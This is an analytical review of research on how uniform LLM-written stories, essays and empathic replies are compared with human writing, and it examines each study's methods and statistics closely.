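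The researchers converted each sentence into an embedding and measured how far the text moved from one sentence to the next. Human writers alternate between staying on a subject and leaving it abruptly, so the size of these jumps varies. In the *New Yorker* endings, the ratio of this variation to the average jump was 0.105. The ratio was 8 percent lower in the base model's continuations and 22 percent lower in the fully trained version's. The model's text also had neutral sentences in place of strong emotions. The gap between people and the model was largest for *The New Yorker* and smaller for the other two collections, which is another reason to be wary of results that rely on one human baseline.

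These measurements describe how evenly a single story moves, but they don't show whether a model's plots differ from one story to another. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines plot more directly, using Chinese web fiction. It builds on the work of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who described folktales as sequences of 31 recurring "functions", such as a prohibition, its violation and the hero's departure. The researchers adapted his list to modern web novels, ending up with 34 functions, and had three Chinese models continue the same opening text five times each.

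Doubao's five continuations contained only two sequences of functions, which differed only at the fourth step, where two continuations had a loss of memory and three had a fight. DeepSeek-R1's five sequences all differed, although each included a victory or defeat near the end. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models tend toward a battle plot, which they identify by an opening scene, a struggle and an outcome. Their published sequences only partly support this, because just two of the fifteen contain all three elements.

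The study did not compare the models' continuations with human ones, and its human novels were also formulaic. In each of six types of scene, at least 60 percent of the sampled passages followed a default order. The researchers blame the models' sameness on a poor grasp of narrative functions, because the best models identified only 36 percent of them in a test. But a model that is bad at labeling plot steps under an unfamiliar scheme may still be able to vary them.

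### Which of two stories is closer to a third?

D K and Hatzel compared human stories with one another as well as with models' stories. They took 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum and two human stories for each prompt, all 200 to 300 words long with at least 100 upvotes. The two writers posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have borrowed from the other. Ten models, ranging from small versions of OLMo to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, each wrote two stories per prompt.

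In each triplet, one story is the reference and the other two are candidates. Human judges were instructed to compare theme, course of action and outcome, and to ignore style, names and the concrete setting.

With this design, nobody has to decide how similar two stories must be to count as the same. QUDsim's matches depend on a chosen threshold, but a triplet judge only has to pick which candidate is closer to the reference. Two judges can disagree about how alike the three stories are and still agree that A is closer than B. The effect of the shared prompt also largely cancels out, because the prompt makes both candidates more like the reference. However, the results have no absolute scale. They don't measure how many plots a model has, and they depend on which other writers are in the pool.

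Two people judged each of 100 triplets. The table shows the comparisons in which one candidate was more closely connected to the reference than the other.

| Reference story by | Candidates by | Triplets | Preferred candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Another model, a person | 28 | The other model, 91.1% |
| A model | The same model, a person | 7 | The same model, 100% |
| A model | The same model, another model | 18 | The same model, 88.9% |
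| A person | Another person, a model | 11 | The model, 72.7% |

The 91.1 percent is the most striking result, but by itself it doesn't show that models are less diverse than people. To see why, treat stories as points in space. Suppose that human stories for a prompt lie at an average squared distance of σ² from their center, and a model's stories at an average squared distance of τ² from theirs. Let d be the distance between the two centers. For stories drawn independently, the expected squared distances are:

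- between two people's stories: 2σ²
- between two of the model's stories: 2τ²
- between a person's story and the model's: σ² + τ² + d²

If the reference story is by the model, another of the model's stories is closer to it than a person's story when τ² is less than σ² + d². This happens if the model varies less than people do, or if it varies just as much but differs from them in some consistent way, such as always ending happily. The same reasoning applies to two models that share such a habit.

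When a person wrote the reference, the model's story is closer to it than another person's if τ² + d² is less than σ². That can happen only if τ is smaller than σ, so the model's stories must vary less than people's do. The last row of the table is therefore the one that tests diversity.

It is also one of the rows with the weakest evidence. The judges chose the model's story in 8 of 11 triplets, and random choices would favor the model at least that strongly about 11 percent of the time. The evidence for the 91.1 percent is much stronger. Both judges chose the other model's story in 24 of the 28 triplets and the person's story in one, and they split on three.

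Most of the evidence on diversity comes from automated judgments. D K and Hatzel applied their embeddings of theme, events and outcome to 53,240 triplets covering people and all ten models. When the reference story was by a person, the other human story was closer to it in 30.8 percent of comparisons. This figure would have been about half if people and models varied equally and did not differ in any consistent way. When the reference was by one of the seven larger models, that model's other story was closer in mostly 80 to 90 percent of comparisons, though Kimi K2.5 was lower at 73.9 percent. Human stories were closer to a model's reference in only 9.2 to 16.8 percent of comparisons.

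The human figure of 30.8 percent comes from 880 comparisons, but these reuse the same 44 pairs of human stories, so a few unusual pairs could shift it noticeably. Still, the gap between it and the models' figures is large, and the small set of human judgments shows a difference in the same direction.

D K and Hatzel think that as models grow larger and receive more post-training, they converge on a "mean" story, close to many human stories but without the differences among them. In the notation above, a model that always wrote the story at the human center would have τ and d equal to zero. The squared distance between its story and a typical human story would be σ², half the squared distance between two people's stories. The model's story would therefore seem more like each person's story than other people's stories do, even though the model wrote the same story every time.

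They tested this interpretation by comparing human stories with those from three groups of models separately, using GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 picked the other human story only 6.8 percent of the time against four frontier models, 21.6 percent against open models of around 30 billion parameters, and 50 percent against the small OLMo models. The small models' stories were also repetitive, but presumably in a way that human stories rarely resemble.

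These three percentages include only GPT-5's most confident judgments, which favors easy cases, though the trend held without that filter. GPT-5's instructions also listed setting, tone and style among the points to compare, whereas the human guidelines excluded style and concrete setting. Some of the similarity GPT-5 detected may therefore come from features other than plot. This objection applies less to the embeddings of theme, events and outcome.

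In another check, each story in a triplet came from a different prompt. Models' stories still resembled one another more than they resembled people's, but the pattern was weaker, and the human candidate was the closer match up to 31.9 percent of the time. Some of the models' sameness therefore carries over from prompt to prompt.

These results may not extend to longer stories or to other kinds of writers. A 250-word story has room for perhaps one turn of events. The human writers were mostly amateurs who had picked prompts they liked, and the upvote requirement removed their less popular work. Professional writers might vary more, or they might share conventions that forum users lack.

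### StoryScope: a matched corpus of longer stories

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied published fiction and far longer texts, using a corpus of 61,608 stories with an average length of 4,753 words.

1. They took 10,272 human short stories from Books3, a large collection of digitized books. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each story and wrote a prompt of up to 120 words that could have led to it. Each prompt also had a target length.
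2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote one story per prompt.
3. For 100 of the prompts, GPT-5.1 turned all six stories into structured outlines. These covered the characters and their motives, the chain of events, the order of telling, and what the story withholds and when it reveals it.
4. GPT-5.1 compared the six outlines for each prompt without knowing who had written which, and noted where they diverged.
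5. From these notes, it proposed questions with fixed sets of answers, such as how often the story jumps in time. The researchers merged near-duplicates, which reduced 408 questions to 304.
6. Gemini 3 Flash read every story in the corpus and answered the 304 questions, so that each story became a list of answers, or features.
7. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize the writer from the features and tested it on 8,262 stories from 1,377 prompts that it had not seen.

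When the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the full texts instead of the outlines in step 3, the resulting questions were mostly about things like vocabulary, humor and imagery. Only 6 of the 20 most useful features were the same with both methods.

The test of structure without style excluded the 39 style questions and 8 others that depended on style. With the remaining 257 features, the classifier distinguished human stories from model stories with a macro-F1 of 93.2 percent. Macro-F1 is the simple average of the F1 for human stories and the F1 for model stories, so a classifier cannot score well by attributing everything to models, which wrote five-sixths of the corpus. The score was 96.0 percent with the style features included and 85.8 percent with only the style features.

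The human stories were longer on average, but this doesn't explain the result, since the classifier again scored 93.2 on a subset with matched lengths. The score also fell only slightly, from 95.5 to 93.9, after Gemini edited clichés and overwrought passages out of 278 of its own stories. Ordinary classifiers that use the full text did better, at up to 99.9 percent, so the features are mainly useful for showing how the stories differ.

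| Narrative choice | People | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choice brings the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution comes through inner understanding | 27% | 47% |
| Emotion appears mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |

The typical model story follows one line of events, is resolved by the protagonist's own decision and has a narrator who explains what the events meant. Models give a frightened character a tight chest and cold sweat, where a human author might just write that she was afraid. Human stories jump around in time slightly more, averaging 2.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.12 for the models' stories.

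The models share a general manner of storytelling, but they also have traits of their own. When the classifier had to identify which of the six writers produced a story, it scored 68.4 percent without style features, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. Events escalate less in Claude's stories than in any other writer's, and 62 percent of Claude's stories treat literary tradition with reverence, against 39 to 56 percent for the other writers. Gossip moves the plot in 64 percent of GPT-5.4's stories, against 44 to 55 percent elsewhere, and GPT-5.4's stories upset the reader's expectations more often than other models' stories do. Gemini's stories have the tidiest endings and the bleakest settings. DeepSeek's stories supply important background early. Kimi's have the fewest distinctive traits, and the classifier often confused them with Gemini's and DeepSeek's.

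### Separability and diversity

A classifier can tell people's stories from models' stories if the two differ consistently in any respect. It could easily recognize the work of a model that always had the narrator state the moral in the last line, even if every plot were different.

A second matched corpus, from *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, contains a difference of this kind. Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) gave four models the first sentences of English and German works published between 1780 and 1940, collected 8,000 stories, and classified how each sentence treats space. In the first 15 sentences, about 19 percent of the human sentences conveyed the mood or sensory feel of a place, such as a stuffy smell in a corner, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4.1 in English. This difference may partly reflect a century of changing taste, and in any case an atmospheric opening can lead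 to any plot.

Showing low diversity requires measuring how widely each writer's stories are spread. Russell and colleagues measured this in several ways, including one they call rarity. For each story, they took the average distance to its 25 nearest neighbors in the space of narrative features and ranked that distance against those of the whole pool. Human stories had an average percentile of 0.71 and model stories 0.49. The human story was the rarest of the six versions for 57.8 percent of prompts, compared with the 16.7 percent expected by chance.

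However, the pool contained five model stories for every human one, which favors the human side. If human and model stories filled separate regions of the same size with equal variety, the human region would hold a fifth as many stories, so its stories would have more distant neighbors and count as rarer. In ten dimensions, the distances would be about 17 percent greater (5^(1/10) ≈ 1.17). The real regions overlap, which reduces the effect. A pool with equal numbers of human and model stories would be a fairer test.

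Distance from the center of a group's own stories is a better measure here because it doesn't depend on how many stories the other groups contributed. On average, human stories were 33.2 units from the human center, and each model's stories were 27.4 units from that model's center, so human stories are about a fifth more spread out by this measure.

In the same units, the human center was on average 6.6 from a model's center, and two models' centers were 4.3 apart. These gaps are small compared with the spread within each writer's work. The individual stories are widely scattered, although Russell and colleagues describe the models as a tight cluster. The classifier succeeds by combining many small differences.

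The typical choices also give some support to the idea that models are less diverse. A question adds more variety when stories split evenly on it than when nearly all of them have the same answer. For comments on the theme, human stories split 52 to 48, which gives an effective number of 2.0, and model stories split 77 to 23, which gives 1.7. The human figure is closer to an even split in eleven of the fourteen distinguishing choices that Russell and colleagues list as percentages. The exceptions are philosophical debate in dialogue, introducing the main character through external description, and resolution through inner understanding. But the researchers selected these fourteen because people and models differ on them, so the choices are not a fair sample of everything in a story.

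That selection begins early in the pipeline, because GPT-5.1 proposed questions from notes about where the six writers diverged. Aspects of plot that vary equally in every writer's stories were less likely to become questions. This should help the classifier, but its effect on the measured spread is harder to predict.

StoryScope also has only one story per model for each prompt, so it shows how a model's stories vary across thousands of premises but not how much a model repeats itself when given the same prompt many times. The triplet study and the continuation studies address that question more directly.

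### What the inferred prompts and labels contribute

The human writers in StoryScope never saw the prompts. Gemini derived them from the finished stories, with instructions to convey each story's essence, theme and style. One prompt asked for a story about a forensic investigator, Temperance Brennan, whose work changes her view of the living and the dead. Such a prompt gives the model the intended meaning before it starts writing. If its narrator then spells out that meaning, the model may be following the prompt as much as showing a general habit of explaining.

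Single-track plots may have a similar explanation. A 120-word summary has room for a story's main plot but seldom for its subplots, so a model would have to invent its own, while the human story still contains them. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi also wrote only about half the requested length, which left less room for subplots. The classifier did no worse when story lengths were matched, but the percentages for individual choices come from stories of unequal length.

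The prompts can also hide sameness, because they give each model thousands of premises that human authors invented. The stories probably vary more than they would if the model had to come up with its own premises. The triplet study avoids this problem because both its people and its models worked from ideas that someone had already posted. StoryScope could fix it by commissioning new human stories from the inferred prompts.

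Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, left the human stories out for this reason and analyzed 51,240 of the model stories. The aim was to find out how the prompt affects the likeness between different models. For every prompt, Payam found the three others closest to it in meaning. The analysis then compared two distances: D_same, between two models' stories for one prompt, and D_matched, between one model's story for that prompt and the other model's stories for the three similar prompts. The residual convergence index is the proportional difference:

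RCI = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

Across seven aspects of narrative, the index averaged 0.409, meaning that stories for the same prompt were about 41 percent closer than stories for similar prompts. The index was lower when the comparison prompts were more alike. It was 0.25 among the 690 prompts whose nearest neighbor had a similarity of at least 0.75, and 0.17 when the minimum similarity was 0.80. This decline is what one would expect if much of the likeness between two models' stories comes from the details of the prompt they share, though prompts with such close neighbors may be unusual in other ways.

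The index measures likeness tied to a particular prompt, not habits that models show whatever the prompt. If every model story had the same answer to some question, that question would add nothing to either distance. Both averages would shrink by the same proportion, and the index would stay the same. Models that always tell the same story could therefore still have a low index.

Payam also checked Gemini's labels. For 400 stories and 14 of the questions, an AI system drafted new labels, and Payam reviewed them without seeing the originals. With the new labels, the average distance between stories for the same prompt rose from 0.138 to 0.320, and the index fell from 0.380 to 0.187. In a subset of 200 stories, the old and new labels agreed 85.5 percent of the time on whether the narration is in the first or third person, but only 28.5 percent on whether the protagonist takes the initiative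 and 34.5 percent on how fully the ending closes the story.

Russell and colleagues had found much better agreement, averaging 0.84 after correction for chance, but they checked only 12 stories. Payam's labels come from one reviewer with AI help, so they are not a definitive standard either. They do show that Gemini's labels can make model stories look considerably more alike than another reading of the same stories would. Payam relabeled no human stories. If Gemini's labels make those look more alike to the same degree, the human stories' greater variety could remain after relabeling, but if Gemini detects variety more readily in human writing, part of the difference comes from the labels.

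## Essays and arguments: discourse comparisons and writing experiments

An essay's structure is the claim it defends, the reasons it gives and their order. Some researchers compare essays by models with essays by people on the same question. Others ask a model to revise a person's draft, or have people write with a model, and measure what changes. Those experiments are closer to how people use AI, but many measure style or quality instead of argument.

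### Changing the content to expose a template

If a model answers the same prompt twice with the same structure, the prompt may be the reason. Namuduri and colleagues reduced this problem by using pairs of prompts that differ in only one idea. One prompt asked for a story in which the head of NASA explains to the incoming president why the Earth's flatness is kept secret. In the variant, the secret is that the Earth is the center of the solar system. Any structure that appears in both stories is more likely to be the model's own template.

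In both of Gemini 1.5 Flash's stories, an official briefs a leader, explains how and why the government has kept the secret, and reflects on the burden of preventing social upheaval. GPT-4o's story for the flat-Earth prompt follows the same plot. A human writer given that prompt wrote the story as a recollection. The prompt calls for an explanation to a president, so the briefing is unsurprising, but the models added the threat of upheaval.

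The study used QUDsim, which compares texts by the implicit questions they answer, to compare obituaries, stories and blog posts. Models' texts shared more structure with one another than with human texts. Even when different models wrote obituaries of different people, the results were more alike than human obituaries of different people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more formulaic than Gemini in obituaries but less so in fiction. GPT-4o's texts resembled both Claude's and Gemini's more than those two models' texts resembled each other.

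The order of the segments gives a less clear result. Texts by two different models shared an average of 0.8 to 1.2 runs of two matching segments, while a model's text and a human text shared 0.3 to 0.9. The ranges overlap because Claude shared more runs with the human writers (0.90) than with Gemini (0.80), possibly in part because the human texts were longer. These averages also come from very few texts. They are consistent with 15 comparisons for each pair of models and ten for each model with the human writers, so Claude's 0.90 would be nine runs in total.

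The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate of how repetitive models are, because it has only ten human texts, none of them blog posts, to compare with 90 model texts, and the models are from 2024.

### Claims and reasons in public debates

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison and uses current models. Its human essays were 1,039 responses to 195 questions in *Room for Debate*, a *New York Times* series for invited writers, and 448 longer replies in 61 *Boston Review* forums. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7 wrote essays on the same questions.

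Gemini 3 Flash extracted each essay's main argument and supporting reasons, then rated how much each pair of arguments on the same question overlapped. To check these ratings, two of the researchers labeled 100 pairs of main arguments. They agreed on whether the overlap was substantial for 90 percent of the pairs, and Gemini's ratings matched each researcher's labels for 93 percent.

An argument counts as unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlaps with it. Since larger groups offer more chances of overlap, Kim and colleagues calculate the share of unique arguments to expect in random samples of a fixed size m:

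U(m) = average over all arguments i of C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of others that overlap with argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With nine writers and samples of five, an argument with one match has a value of C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70 = 0.5, because half of the samples that contain the argument also contain its match.

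On the newspaper's questions, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent. On the newspaper's question of whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models advised keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others discussed religious purification or how standards of cleanliness differ between cultures.

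The figure of 3.4 percent probably exaggerates the difference. Each model wrote several essays per question, but the researchers reduced them to one representative argument per model before comparing the five models, which discards any variety within a model. Suppose that people and models alike have a 30 percent chance of making the obvious argument and otherwise make one that nobody else makes. In a group of five people, about 77 percent of arguments would be unique. But if each model's representative is its most common argument, the obvious argument would represent all five models, and none would be unique. The human baseline is also unusually varied, since editors presumably invited these writers partly because they would disagree.

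The comparison of supporting reasons is more convincing. In 16 of the newspaper debates, at least three people and all five models defended the same main argument. 41.0 percent of the people's reasons for it were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. People tended to cite a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, or a concrete measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. The models more often appealed to "research" in general or recommended broad safeguards.

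Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a varied set of essays in a single request. The share of unique main arguments within each model's set ranged from 45 percent for GPT-5.5 to 82 percent for Gemini, compared with 65.3 percent for humans. Models can therefore vary their main arguments when asked to.

Each model's varied set covered 50 to 55 percent of the distinct human arguments, which the researchers consider only a partial recovery. Yet people cover one another's arguments less well. If 65.3 percent of human arguments are unique in samples of about five, four other writers reproduce only about 35 percent of a person's arguments. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the one for models counts a group of overlapping arguments once, but a second panel of people might well have covered less than half. The arguments the models missed were mostly ones that only one person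 had made. Together, the five models recovered 67.8 percent of the arguments made by one person and 98.1 percent of those made by several.

Supporting reasons were harder to vary. In another test, the models received a human writer's main argument, biography and tone, and wrote as that person. When one model wrote as several people who shared a main argument, 18.4 percent of its reasons were unique, less than half the human rate.

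Memorization of old debates probably doesn't explain these results. In six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, some too recent to be in the training data of three of the models, 84.0 percent of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 percent of the models'.

### The order of an argument

Gemini 3 Flash also labeled the role of each paragraph, such as thesis, support, rebuttal, concession or proposal. The models were more likely than people to open with a thesis and end with a proposal. In the newspaper debates, the models followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29.4 percent of the time, and people did so 12.3 percent of the time. People followed support with more support 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the models. Asking the models for varied essays changed this order only slightly.

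The labels are unreliable. Two researchers assigned a paragraph the same roles only 54.2 percent of the time, and Gemini matched their final labels 51.3 percent of the time. Random errors would tend to hide a difference between people and models, but Gemini may also recognize proposals more easily in the models' explicit prose, which would exaggerate the difference. Even if the typical order does differ reliably, the rest of the essay could still vary.

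Arguments can also recur within a single debate. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had four models debate 71 motions in six languages, with eight turns per debate, and used embeddings to match each new claim to the most similar earlier one. Claims resembled earlier ones more in Chinese than in English, and an instruction to add something new reduced the similarity in every language. But the score does not distinguish repetition from rebuttal, which has to mention the claim it answers. It also compares claims only within a debate, so it doesn't measure whether separate debates follow the same course.

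Models' feedback on essays appears to lack variety, much as their essays do. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared models' essay feedback and mathematics exercises with human-written ones. The models' texts had 78 percent higher word overlap and 51 percent higher embedding similarity, and they covered a narrower range of teaching approaches. Additional training and prompts for diversity mostly varied the surface form.

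### A model rewrites 1,375 student essays

When a model revises a person's draft, the person has already supplied an argument. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays, on either car-free cities or the US Electoral College, under three different prompts. One prompt simply asked it to improve the essay, and another told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. The third asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and improve the logic between paragraphs. GPT-5-mini also wrote 1,375 essays from the assignment alone, for a total of 6,875 including the originals.

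GPT-5 scored every essay three times on six scales, five for structure and one for overall quality. Average quality rose under all three prompts. The table shows how the variance of the structural scores changed relative to the students' original essays.

| Scale | "Improve" | Specific instructions | "In your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Structural originality | −36% | −29% | −52% |
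| Argument depth | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Plurality of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Cohesion scores converged mainly because weak essays improved. When the prompt was simply to improve the essay, the average score of the least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while that of the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The weak essays had contained grammatical errors and fragmented paragraphs, so much of the lost variation was in skill. Essays with the same cohesion score can still make different arguments in different orders.

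Structural originality, meaning departure from standard templates, is closer to structural diversity. The average score of the 34 most original essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05, and that of the 505 least original rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again.

Inoshita and colleagues emphasize argument depth, where specific instructions increased the variance and vague ones reduced it. They conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI. However, the scoring scale may explain these opposite effects. GPT-5 seems to have given whole-number scores, and the variance of such scores depends on their average. If a share p of essays scores 4 and the rest score 3, the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when nearly every essay scores 3.

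The original essays averaged 2.13 for depth, so the formula gives a variance of about 0.11. The essays improved without specific instructions averaged 3.04, which gives 0.04, and those improved with specific instructions averaged 3.36, which gives 0.23. The actual variances were 0.07, 0.04 and 0.14. Two are smaller than the formula gives, as expected after averaging three scores, but the variances fall and rise in the same way. The essays that GPT-5-mini wrote without any student draft had almost the same average and spread as those improved with specific instructions. The higher variance with specific instructions therefore need not reflect differences between the students' ideas.

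The results also depend on the topic. Plurality of perspectives became more varied only for the Electoral College essays, and movement between abstract and concrete became more varied only for the car-free cities essays. One family of models did both the writing and the scoring, and there were no human scores to check GPT-5's scores against. Students took no part in the rewriting, so nobody could reject a suggestion.

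### People writing and revising with a model

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 participants, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini, and about half of those relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people without access. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them.

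Access to the model was assigned randomly, but participants decided how much to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues' figures for essays written entirely by models suggest a milder version of the same effect. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4 percent of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1 percent of human essays, but only 9.4 percent of the models' essays and 7.2 percent of the human essays were neutral.

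Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in another experiment, which used 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The students had revised their drafts after receiving expert comments, and GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts with the same comments. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them farther and in a common direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

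Some edits changed an essay's claims. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but that America is still not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

If every essay moved by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them would stay the same, so a common direction does not by itself reduce diversity. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the revised essays as less diverse, but they rely largely on two-dimensional maps, which cannot preserve all the distances between embeddings. Some of the movement is also a change of style, since the models' general revisions cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent. The experiment is good evidence that models push essays toward a similar tone and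 sometimes a similar position, but weaker evidence that they reduce the number of different arguments.

### Style and ideas across many writers

Changes in published writing can show whether such effects extend beyond experiments. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) analyzed more than 880,000 texts. It tracked how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text each month in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. This variance trended downward in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. The share of AI-written text helped predict later variance for Reddit and the abstracts but not for news. These are correlations over time, so other changes in who was writing could have contributed.

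A controlled experiment in the same study produced a more precise estimate. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished 2,000 Reddit stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT. The statistically significant reductions in the variance of complexity ranged from 21 to 50 percent. The variance rose in one case, from 0.0090 to 0.0111, when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, though this could have been chance. The polishing changed the content little, as measured by embedding similarity, which exceeded 0.95 for 87 percent of the comparisons between original and rewritten texts.

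These findings concern surface form. A model that polishes a finished text already has an argument to work from, so the experiment does not test whether the model would produce varied arguments itself. High embedding similarity also does not guarantee that an edit preserved the argument. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed a claim by exchanging two words.

Writing with AI help appears to make people's ideas modestly less diverse. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work and found a small loss in the diversity of meanings, which was larger when the task restricted which ideas were suitable. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result with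 AI help would be more homogeneous than one without it about 59 percent of the time.

How people use a model may matter as much as whether they have access to one. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, participants who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays that covered much the same range as essays by people without access.

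## Conversations: the order of moves in replies and dialogues

Researchers have studied the order of moves most closely in emotional support, where people describe a breakup or a bad week at work and hope for comfort. Their troubles differ, so replies can follow the same order of moves while sharing little content.

### A template for empathic replies

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, divided supportive replies into ten kinds of move, which they call tactics. The template they found uses seven of these, each with its own letter:

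- X: emotional expression, such as "I'm so sorry"
- P: paraphrasing what the person said
- V: validating the person's feelings
- A: advice
- I: information
- E: empowerment, or praise for the person's strength or ability
- R: reappraisal, or a new way of seeing the situation

The other three tactics are questions, offers of personal help and self-disclosure, in which writers describe their own experiences.

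Human coders marked the phrases that expressed each tactic and merged consecutive repeats, turning each reply into a short string of letters. Three pieces of advice in a row, for example, became a single A. On a test set of 100 replies, agreement among three coders was 0.78 after correction for chance.

The template is a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. In this notation, [PV]+ means one or more letters from the set P and V, in any order, and X? means an optional X. The full template is:

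X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

A reply that matches the template opens by paraphrasing and validating, with or without expressing sympathy first. It then alternates between practical passages (advice, information and paraphrase) and encouraging ones (validation, emotion, empowerment and reappraisal). A shorter reply also matches if it reaches the first practical passage and follows the template until the reply ends.

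Suppose a woman writes that her sister has not spoken to her since their mother's funeral. The table parses an invented reply.

| Text | Tactic | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry. | X | X? |
| Your sister has been silent since the funeral, | P | [PV]+ |
| and anyone would find that painful. | V | [PV]+ |
| You could send her a short note. | A | [AIP]+ |
| Many people find a letter easier to answer than a call. | I | [AIP]+ |
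| Her silence may be grief rather than anger. | R | [VXER]+ |
| If she answers, suggest a walk together. | A | [AIP]+ |
| You've been very patient with her. | E | [VXER]+ |
| Consider seeing a grief counselor, too. | A | [AIP]+ |

The string is XPVAIRAEA, and the template covers all nine letters. If the reply ended with an extra question, it would still match, but the template would cover nine of ten letters. A reply that began "My brother did the same to me for a year" would not match, because it opens with self-disclosure.

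### How the template was found and tested

Gueorguieva and colleagues developed the template using replies to 101 Reddit posts. Three models wrote 303 of the replies, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or related fields wrote 290. A search program built the template step by step, favoring extensions that matched a larger share of the replies and covered a larger share of each matching reply. The researchers then chose among the best candidates by hand.

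A template found this way may fit chance features of the sample, so its score on the replies used to find it is probably too high. The researchers therefore tested the finished template on replies by three newer models to 1,000 Reddit posts. For comparison, they used the most upvoted human comment of at least 100 words on each post.

| Replies by | Replies that match | Share of a matching reply covered |
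|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| People with psychology degrees | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| **Held-out study** | | |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The template still matched most of the new models' replies, although the match rate fell from 83–90 percent to 60–83 percent. Overfitting may explain some of the drop, but the second study also tested different models and replaced the human coders with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose labels had an F1 of only 0.70 against theirs.

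The template's two alternating sets, [AIP] and [VXER], together contain all seven lettered tactics, so once a reply has reached its first practical passage, those tactics can come in any order and still fit. The later parts of the template exclude only questions, self-disclosure and offers of help. The models seldom use these three tactics, so lengthening the template loses few matches among their replies. For Qwen2.5, the opening and first practical passage alone match 91.1 percent of replies, and the full template matches 90.1 percent. For the people in the first study, the share falls from 61.0 to 40.3 percent. The models' replies thus have a common opening and a narrow set of tactics, but the template is weak evidence of a fixed order after that.

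The low human figures show that people depart from the models' pattern, but people could still have a pattern of their own, because the researchers designed the template to describe models' replies. In the second study, 68.2 percent of the Reddit comments included self-disclosure. None of the models' replies in the first study did, which is unsurprising because a chatbot has no past to describe. The instructions also differed, since the models had to write 100 to 150 words as a peer supporter, while the paid writers wrote as a close friend, at any length.

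The number of different tactics in each reply is better evidence of human variety. In the second study, it had a standard deviation of 1.9 among commenters and about 1.0 for each model. The gap was smaller in the first study, where the standard deviation was 1.5 for people and 1.0 to 1.2 for the models.

### Readers prefer the formulaic replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues also had 500 people rate the replies from the first study without knowing who had written them. The models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 on a five-point empathy scale, and the human writers' replies averaged 3.71. Sameness across replies therefore doesn't necessarily make any single reply worse.

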